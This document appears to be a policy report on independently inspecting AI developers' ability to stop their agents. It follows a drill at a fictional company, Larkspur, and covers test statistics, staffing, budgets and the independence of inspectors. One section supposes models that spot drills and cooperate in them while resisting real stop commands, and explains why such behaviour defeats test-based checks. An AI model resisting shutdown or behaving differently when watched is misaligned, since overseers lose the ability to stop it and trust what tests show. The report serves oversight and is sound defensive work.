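| 02:49 | Monitoring pages the on-call engineer | 9 |
| 02:57 | The engineer calls the head of research, who does not answer | 17 |
| 03:05 | A deputy orders the stop | 25 |
| 03:09 | The last agent at Larkspur's own site stops | 29 |
| 03:38 | The last agent at the partner cloud stops | 58 |
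| 03:50 | Staff report that everything has stopped, having found one planted copy | 70 |
| 04:10 | The director ends the drill with the other copy still running | 90 |

Larkspur failed the drill. Detection took nine minutes, the decision took 16 even without the head of research, and stopping the agents on Larkspur's own machines took four more. But the night-time number in the partner's contract was for a sales office, so the engineer needed almost half an hour to reach someone who could help. The planted copy that staff missed was also in the partner's cloud, under an old account that Larkspur's inventory did not cover.

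If all 2,000 agents had been misbehaving at ten actions a minute, the 1,500 at Larkspur's site would have taken 435,000 actions before they stopped. The 500 at the partner's site, a quarter of the agents, would have taken 290,000, or 40% of the total. An inspector who had tested only Larkspur's site would have seen the last agent stop after 29 minutes and might well have passed the company.

### Restart, report and retest

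Before Larkspur restarts the run, its engineers have to remove the planted copies, delete the dummy credentials and use the logs to establish which mechanism stopped each group of agents. In 1983, staff at the Salem nuclear plant restarted their reactor without establishing which mechanism had shut it down. Larkspur then starts 20 agents, then 200, then all 1,500 at its own site. The 500 at the partner cloud stay off until that part of the drill succeeds.

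The director holds a debriefing the same morning, while people still remember what they did. Managers hear at once about any fault that is dangerous now, such as the wrong telephone number. A few days later, Larkspur and the regulator receive the written report at the same time. It lists the times, the pass mark, the planted copies that staff missed, and the sites and models that the drill did not cover.

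The report does not name the engineers. Zhang and colleagues recommend reviews that do not assign personal blame, and Communications of the ACM advises companies to fix the fault instead of reprimanding someone. If the on-call engineer lost a bonus over the half-hour spent looking for a telephone number, colleagues would have a good reason to hide their own delays. This protection would not cover a manager who deliberately ignored a stop order.

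The IVO returns within 30 days to retest the partner's night contact and the inventory. It chooses a different hour and plants the copies in different places, so staff can't pass by remembering the answers. Later, it runs a complete surprise drill with a new scenario.

### How many successes are enough

Suppose Larkspur passes the retest. One success does not show how reliable its stop procedure is, because an unreliable procedure sometimes works.

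There is a standard formula for this. If a procedure works with probability R each time, and the trials do not affect each other, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, an inspector needs enough trials that a less reliable procedure would probably have failed at least one. The number of trials without failure is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence, a procedure that falls short of the claimed reliability has at most a one-in-20 chance of passing all the trials.

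Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the formula to ask how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The answer was 275 million miles without a death, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover. Stopping AI agents requires far fewer trials, but still far too many for full drills:

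| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Successes needed without a failure | Time at four full drills a year | Time at 100 component tests a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 15 years | 1 night |
| 99% | 299 | 75 years | 3 nights |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 749 years | 30 nights |

An inspector needs 59 trials without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that a procedure works at least 95% of the time, according to Quality Digest. For 99.9% of the time, the number rises to 2,995, according to the documentation of `reliability`, a software package for engineers. After a year of four successful drills, an inspector could claim with 95% confidence only that the procedure works at least 47% of the time.

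If the inspector runs 59 trials, a single failure voids the claim of 95% reliability. The inspector can allow for one failure, but then needs 93 trials to support the same claim. The inspector has to choose between these before testing starts, because a developer that could keep adding trials after each failure would have more chances to pass.

Full drills are therefore useful for finding faults but don't estimate reliability well. Larkspur's drill found a bad telephone number and an incomplete inventory in one night. Component tests can supply the many trials needed to estimate reliability, as they do for rockets. However, they cover only the controls that someone has listed, and people are harder to test thousands of times.

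### Related trials

The table's estimate of 30 nights is probably too optimistic, because it treats all 100 tests in a night as independent. The tests would normally use the same stop service, running the same software, so all 100 would succeed or fail together depending on whether the service had a fault that night.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much this can matter. In their model, x is the chance that any one trial fails, and λ is the chance that a failure follows another failure. The chance of n successes in a row is

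(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

Take a stop command that fails 5% of the time. The formula gives its chance of passing 59 trials in a row:

| Chance that one failure follows another (λ) | Chance of 59 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in independent trials | 5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 100% | 95% |

In the last row, the 59 successes count as only one. If each night's 100 tests at Larkspur also counted as only one, it would need 2,995 nights, or more than eight years, to show 99.9% reliability. The true figure is between 30 and 2,995 nights.

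Larkspur can make its tests less alike by spreading them over different clusters, hours and kinds of work, and by restarting the stop service between some of them. Salako and Zhao note that independence is a more reasonable assumption when the software and its surroundings effectively reset between trials. With their method, an assessor can state in advance how much they doubt the assumption, then calculate the most cautious conclusion that the results support. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that such doubts sometimes change the conclusion very little and sometimes too much to ignore, so an inspector has to do the calculation for each case.

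### When the model recognises the drill

The formula also fails if a model behaves differently in a test. Somani and colleagues warn that models may do this, which would make test-based detection less reliable.

Suppose a model interferes with stop commands and makes 20% of real ones fail. If it mistook every drill for a real emergency, the developer's chance of 59 successes in 59 independent trials would be about two in a million. Now suppose the model recognises nine drills out of ten and cooperates in those. Each trial then has only a 2% chance of failing, and the chance of 59 successes rises to 30%. If the model recognises every drill and cooperates, the developer will always pass, however many drills it runs.

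Randomly stopping real work, in the style of Chaos Monkey, partly avoids this problem, because an agent doing an ordinary research job has no drill to recognise before the stop command arrives. But that agent probably also has no reason to resist, so the result may not apply to an agent that is already working against its operators.

If a model resists being stopped, it is better to test controls that work without its cooperation. The inspector can have a scripted program or a human expert try to keep an agent running after the stop command. This test produces a list of weaknesses but no reliable success rate, much like the simulated attacks that European banks pay for.

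### A schedule for a changing system

How soon an inspector should repeat a test depends on its cost and on how quickly the result goes out of date. For Larkspur, this might lead to the following schedule:

| When | What happens | Who knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Every night | Software stops 100 test agents, tries their old credentials and raises a dummy alert | Everyone |
| Every month | Staff practise one function, such as reaching the partner cloud at night | Everyone taking part |
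| Every quarter | The IVO runs a surprise drill, at least once a year at night and at least once with a decision-maker absent | A few people |
| Every year | Staff stop every copy of one live model after moving its customers to another | Staff and customers |
| After a major change | The IVO retests whatever the change could have affected | Depends on the test |

The announced drills let staff practise and make it safe to run larger tests. The surprise drills measure how staff respond when they are not ready. If Larkspur has six on-call teams, four surprise drills a year would test each team only once every 18 months. However, more frequent surprise drills might lead staff to assume that a real alert was another drill, so Larkspur should require them to stop the agents first, even if they suspect a drill.

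Older industries use longer cycles. American nuclear plants hold a full emergency exercise every two years, and large European banks generally have hired attackers test their defences at least every three. These intervals suit organisations whose main equipment changes slowly. The leading AI companies released models at least every three months in 2026. At that rate, a developer would release at least eight models between exercises held two years apart and 12 between tests held three years apart.

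The formula for counting successes has the same limitation. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock's reasoning assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. If either does, the earlier successes may no longer count. Larkspur could repeat 3,000 component tests in the month after a change, but it could never rebuild a long record of full drills.

US federal agencies must exercise or test their emergency plans at least once a year, according to Grance and colleagues, who advise further exercises or tests after changes. Netflix's pace of change is closer to that of AI development. Its engineers changed the live system hundreds of times a day, so the company ran Chaos Monkey continuously on weekdays and held a monthly drill for the loss of an entire region.

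A retest need not repeat everything. The IVO should retest containment and monitoring when a developer adds a new model, check the inventory and the stop command on a new cluster, and test credentials and delegated tasks on a new agent platform (the software that gives agents their tools and accounts). The rules should cover internal research models, like the one behind most of the July attack, as well as products.

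"Major change" needs a definition, or a developer could call every new model a minor update. The IVO could require a retest whenever a model gains a new kind of tool, scores much higher on tests of hacking ability, or has had more than a set amount of further training. Smaller changes would trigger only the automatic tests.

Developers will object that retests delay releases, and functional exercises can take three to six months to plan. The IVO could shorten the planning by keeping a stock of prepared scenarios and changing the details each time. Larkspur could also run 100 agents on a new model as soon as the automatic tests succeed, and wait for the surprise drill before running all 2,000.

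## Staff, independence and payment

A schedule like Larkspur's would keep a team of inspectors busy all year. The team needs people who understand data centres and cloud accounts as well as AI models, and somebody has to pay them without gaining influence over their findings.

### A team of eight

A full evaluation of an AI model takes an unusually wide range of experts. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues mention specialists in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A shutdown audit is much narrower. For Larkspur, an IVO might assemble this team:

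| Role | Full-time posts | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Lead inspector | 1 | Signs the report and answers for all of it |
| Data-centre operations | 1.5 | Checks the inventory, job records and power readings |
| Cloud identity and networks | 1.5 | Tests revoked credentials and inspects the partner cloud |
| Incident response | 1 | Assesses how on-call staff handle alerts, and reviews past incidents |
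| Model evaluation | 1 | Matches the containment tests to what the model can do |
| Exercise design | 1 | Writes the scenarios and directs the drills |
| Statistics | 0.5 | Sets sample sizes and the number of trials |
| Law | 0.5 | Reads the cloud contracts and handles access and confidentiality |

Only the model evaluator needs a skill found mainly in AI companies and the organisations that test them. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised evaluation organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. Security auditing is well established, and many people outside AI can trace a credential or run an emergency exercise. The shortage of AI experts should therefore limit shutdown inspections less than it limits tests of model behaviour.

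A small IVO may have to borrow some of these people from other firms. The cloud specialist and the data-centre specialist might then each assume that the other had checked the partner's machines. Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, and cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

### The budget

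Salaries are the largest cost. A METR advertisement from March 2026, copied by the jobs site Jobera (2026), offered technical staff $285,548 to $503,116 a year. The midpoint is about $394,000, rounded to $400,000 in the budget below. Assuming benefits and payroll taxes add 25%, each post costs $500,000 a year.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 posts at $500,000 | $4.0 million |
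| Offices, management and vetting | 20% of staff cost | $0.8 million |
| Repeat checks by a second body | 10% of staff cost | $0.4 million |
| Computing to read logs and transcripts | One analysis as large as METR and Redwood's in 2026 | $0.4 million |
| Hired attackers | Two people for three weeks, twice a year, at $5,000 a day each | $0.3 million |
| Secure room, equipment and travel | Allowance | $0.3 million |
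| Insurance | Allowance | $0.2 million |
| Total | | $6.4 million |

The attackers' three weeks are based on a real case. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

The total would be about $4.9 million if every salary were at the bottom of METR's range, and about $7.7 million if every salary were at the top. A developer with $5 billion in revenue, the threshold for continuous assessment in the FRONTIER Act, would spend 0.13% of that revenue on the inspection. A developer with $500 million, the threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, would spend 1.3%, which is a good reason to send smaller developers a smaller team.

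Eight people each working 200 days a year, after leave and training, provide 1,600 person-days. METR and Redwood spent at most 18 person-days on OpenAI's premises. In 2000 the NRC spent 2,165 hours per site, or about 270 person-days, but that figure covers only direct inspection, and the Larkspur team would spend much of its time preparing drills and reading records.

Pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat work on a much smaller scale. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes four-member teams that may each audit up to 15 plants a year. They visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, or at most 12 person-days per plant. But they take the same few measurements everywhere, while Larkspur's inspectors would have to invent new scenarios and retest after every major change.

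Inspecting six developers of Larkspur's size would take 48 inspectors and $38.4 million a year. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at between 21 and 50, so even at the higher figure the work would take nearly all of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, which reported £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff, could do the work with about half of those staff. METR raised commitments of about $71 million, mainly for research, in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for the six inspections for less than two years.

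### Hiring from the companies under inspection

A developer's former engineers would need the least training, but they may have to judge systems they built. California's AB 1405 bars people from an audit for 12 months if they had major responsibility at the company for what is being audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The systems an engineer built will probably have changed a good deal within a year.

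A former employee of an AI company may still hold shares in it when they start work as an inspector, because many AI companies are privately owned and their shares can be hard to sell at short notice. Suppose a former Larkspur engineer holds $2 million in shares, and a failed drill delays a model and cuts the company's value by 5%. The engineer loses $100,000, a quarter of an inspector's yearly salary. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a specific technical question instead of leading the audit.

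Inspectors may also hope to be hired by the developer later, so a waiting period should apply when they leave as well. Some good candidates will refuse a job that bars them from the best-paid employers for a year afterwards. The IVO could pay part of a departing inspector's salary during the wait, which would add to the budget above.

Rotation keeps inspectors from growing too close to the staff they inspect. Gujarat's rules let a firm audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, while the NRC lets resident inspectors stay for seven. Three years seems better for AI, because a developer's systems change so fast that long experience with them is worth less. If the inspectors' terms are staggered, two or three of the eight will leave each year and the others can train their replacements.

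Deciding where to send inspectors next is difficult. An inspector who moves from Larkspur to a rival's site brings detailed knowledge of Larkspur's defences. The IVO could first move such people to scenario writing or repeat checks for a year, but a small organisation won't have many such jobs.

Everyone with access to the inventory of model weights would need a background check. The inspection organisation also needs checking, because it could be a target for attackers. In 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for publicly available models, and they later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government body should do the vetting, because a developer with a veto could reject the inspectors it found most troublesome. Larkspur could object to an inspector and give its reasons, but the regulator would decide.

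### When the developer hires its inspector

Developers currently choose which outside evaluators to work with. This allows an arrangement to start within weeks, lets the developer pick people who understand its systems, and costs taxpayers nothing. Evaluators who compete for work also have a reason to improve their methods.

But evaluators also have a reason to be agreeable. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard from evaluators that they have to be careful if they want developers to let them back in. Neither described a specific finding that an evaluator had softened. Such a case would be hard to prove, because the pressure mostly affects what evaluators decide not to write.

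Jefferson Public Radio quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, comparing the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Her comparison fits a market with several competing IVOs. Developers that want a shutdown certificate could avoid the IVO known for difficult drills, even if nobody asked for a false report.

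Payment is only one source of pressure on inspectors. METR's investigators took no fee from OpenAI but still worried about discouraging future invitations. Inspectors with a legal right to enter would not have this worry, but changing how inspectors are paid won't be enough if developers can still refuse them access.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how payment affects inspectors comes from Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor each year. Auditors, plants and the regulator all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, although the rules looked strict. Besides the three-year limit, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm that filed false reports could lose it.

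Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 of them under new rules and 240 under the old ones, with chance deciding which plants went into which group. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
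- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones.

Under the old rules, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Repeat checks showed that 29% of audit reports falsely put a plant below the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when the true figure was 59%, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research centre the four economists work with.

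The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors can't explain the result.

Pollution also fell, by 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Duflo and colleagues put the reduction, which was mostly in water pollution, at 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely plants' readings vary). The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on reports, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group influence the estimate. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate by almost half, though the economists argue that those readings were genuine.

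The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator rarely closed plants or cut off their electricity when they exceeded a limit by less than half, but usually did so when they emitted more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed the behaviour of the plants most likely to be punished. Honest inspection of a stop command may likewise achieve little if a developer faces no consequences for failing.

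Gujarat adopted the main reforms across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the assignments. Plants pay a fixed price.

### Few developers and few inspectors

Like the plants under the old rules, Larkspur would choose and pay the people who report on it. Gujarat's rules on certification and rotation did not prevent false reports while plants could choose their auditor, and California's rules on registration and conflicts of interest may not prevent them either. But the trial had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in its first year, while AI might have six large developers and four qualified IVOs. That difference changes how well each part of the trial's reform would work for AI.

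Random assignment would still stop a developer from rewarding leniency with another contract. It would do less to keep an IVO and a developer apart, because with four IVOs the same one has a one-in-four chance of returning to Larkspur the next year. The regulator might also draw an IVO that had no expert on Larkspur's cloud provider. It could limit the draw to qualified IVOs, but for some inspections only one might qualify.

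The threat of losing a licence would be weaker for IVOs than for Gujarat's audit firms. Gujarat could strike off one firm and still have dozens, but a state with four IVOs would lose a quarter of its inspectors by striking one off, so officials would be tempted to overlook poor work. Licensing more IVOs early on, even at some expense, would make the threat believable.

Repeat checks suit some tests better than others. A college can measure the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can repeat a surprise drill on staff who have just been through it. With four drills a year and a 20% chance of a check on each, the chance that no drill gets checked is

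0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

so Larkspur's IVO would escape in about two years out of five. The regulator should instead send a second team to watch at least one drill every year, and repeat a sample of the credential and inventory checks. Pay for accuracy would be hard to copy, since Gujarat's scheme ranked auditors against each other on hundreds of readings.

The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show what random assignment would achieve alone. Reports became noticeably more accurate at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that two years may be too short to reveal collusion between auditors and the people who check them, and that their results may not apply to other sectors. J-PAL thinks it reasonable to expect similar results elsewhere. It is probably right about the direction of the effect,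 but it would be unreasonable to expect an 80% fall in false reports in a market a tenth the size.

Audits in Gujarat were priced too low to pay for the work, and anyone could have noticed this without measuring any pollution. Regulators could just as easily check the price of an AI inspection. If an IVO offered to inspect Larkspur for $1 million a year, a regulator should ask which drills it planned to leave out.

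### Assignment, a levy or a state inspectorate

The panel that advised Governor Newsom asked California to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters. The developer could still pay, as plants in Gujarat now do, if the state fixed the fee. This is the smallest change that stops developers from choosing their own inspectors. But it gives that choice to officials, and a governor who disliked a company could send it the harshest IVO every year. A public draw among qualified bodies would remove most of that discretion.

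A levy goes further because developers would no longer pay their inspectors directly. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money for evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. If six developers each earned $5 billion, a levy of 0.13% would raise about $39 million, enough for all six inspections. But a few large contributors may bargain over the budget together, or one may withhold its share, as the United States did with the OPCW. A levy written into tax law would be harder to withhold than a voluntary contribution. The panel's own plan includes a surcharge on audit fees, but it would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, and would not make inspectors more independent.

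Insurers could also pay for inspections. Brundage and colleagues consider them promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer cares about the losses it has agreed to cover, so it might take little interest in a failure that mainly harmed outsiders like Hugging Face, or in a disaster whose claims would far exceed the policy's limit.

The state could employ the inspectors. They would have a right of entry and no contract to lose, and Britain's institute shows that a government can recruit technical staff in large numbers. Pay is one obstacle, since few public agencies can offer a mid-level engineer $400,000. Politics is another, since a legislature can cut the budget and a new administration can order fewer inspections, as has happened at the NRC. If the government wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals, inspectors may also feel a subtle pressure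 to be lenient.

In the European Union, independent experts advise the European Commission, which holds the official powers. TNW reports that 60 experts have sat on a scientific panel under the AI Act since June 2026, with no more than three from any one country. They can issue an alert about a model that poses a serious risk, which allows the Commission to start an investigation. The panel gives the Commission expertise it might struggle to hire, but it does not replace a team that can work overnight in a data centre.

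The best arrangement for Larkspur would probably combine several of these. The regulator would draw an IVO from a list of licensed ones, a compulsory levy would fund its fixed fee, and a small team of state inspectors would watch one drill a year. This would require a legal right of access. It would cost more to administer than the present system and would be excessive for a small developer whose agents can't reach the internet.

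Whoever pays, the inspectors should not sell the developer anything else. In September, California was considering, among other proposals, having independent third parties write safety plans for frontier developers, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). An IVO that had written Larkspur's shutdown plan would be reluctant to find that the plan didn't work. It would have a conflict of interest like that of the security company whose employees both guarded nuclear plants and staged the mock attacks on them.

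### Lawsuits after a failed drill

An IVO with an annual income of $6.4 million could not survive a $50 million lawsuit. Larkspur might bring one if news of a failed drill drove away customers, or if the drill itself interrupted a live service. Brundage and colleagues fear that the threat of lawsuits will lead auditors to decline to inspect the riskiest systems, and recommend legal protection for those who act in good faith and follow good practice.

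The protection should exclude careless work. Otherwise, people harmed by a bad inspection would have nobody to sue. A fair rule might leave Larkspur to bear any losses from a drill that followed the agreed plan, but make the IVO pay if it ignored a stopping rule, for example by continuing after a customer's service had failed.

Developers may want legal protection as well. Under one of California's new laws, a voluntary audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq. This gives developers a reason to volunteer, but also to prefer the cheapest audit a court will accept. A court should therefore ask what the inspectors tested. For example, an audit of Larkspur's written plan should carry little weight in a case about agents that nobody could stop.

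### Staff who know about a fault

Inspectors will learn of some faults only if an employee mentions them. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, and lets companies and the public report possible critical incidents to the state's emergency office (Governor of California, 2025). Newsom's panel would extend the protection to contractors and former employees. The extension matters for shutdown because the person who knows that a stop command fails in a partner's data centre may work for a contractor.

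Inspectors need the same protection from their own employers. At Boeing, staff acting for the FAA kept concerns about the 737 MAX inside the company. A junior inspector at an IVO might similarly hesitate to contradict a lead inspector who wanted to keep a client. Each inspector should be able to contact the regulator directly.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying rewards for information about serious omissions. A reward might reveal an unlisted cluster at a lower cost than a power meter would. But someone might also delay reporting a fault in the hope of a larger reward, so the scheme should pay most for early reports.

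### The duty to report a failure

Evaluators have not always been free to report what they found. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to share its findings with anyone outside the companies. METR rightly did not consider that work an audit.

A failed drill could fall outside the current reporting rules because nothing harmful has happened. The 48-hour deadline that Newsom's panel proposed applies to critical safety incidents. A law on shutdown tests would need to include its own reporting requirement, which should apply to the inspector as well as the developer. If Larkspur cannot stop agents that are doing real work, the IVO should tell the regulator the same day. Less urgent faults can wait for the written report.

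When to publish the results is a separate decision. If every failure were published immediately, Larkspur would fight for easy scenarios, much as nuclear plants did when the NRC graded their mock attacks. Attackers would also learn which control was broken. The regulator could publish the result after the repair, or after 90 days if Larkspur had not made one. That would give Larkspur time to fix the fault and a reason to do it promptly.

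### Checking the inspectors

After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States set up a non-profit board with legal powers to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and it could pay its staff more than a government agency could. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a substantial share of the seats on its board.

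The oversight body could have a second team repeat an inspection with the same access. If the first team found 400 running copies at Larkspur and the second found 412, the body would know that at least one team had made a mistake. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to admit several evaluation groups, with the same access as the company's own safety staff and full control over what they publish. This would make such comparisons easier.

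A planted fault would be a more direct test of an inspector. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They did not need this in Gujarat, because repeat readings served the same purpose. At Larkspur, the oversight body could arrange with one senior manager to leave a harmless copy of a model off the inventory and see whether the IVO found it. The manager would have to keep the secret from both Larkspur's staff and the inspectors. Regulators could judge each IVO's competence better from the share of planted faults it found over several years than from its list of qualifications.
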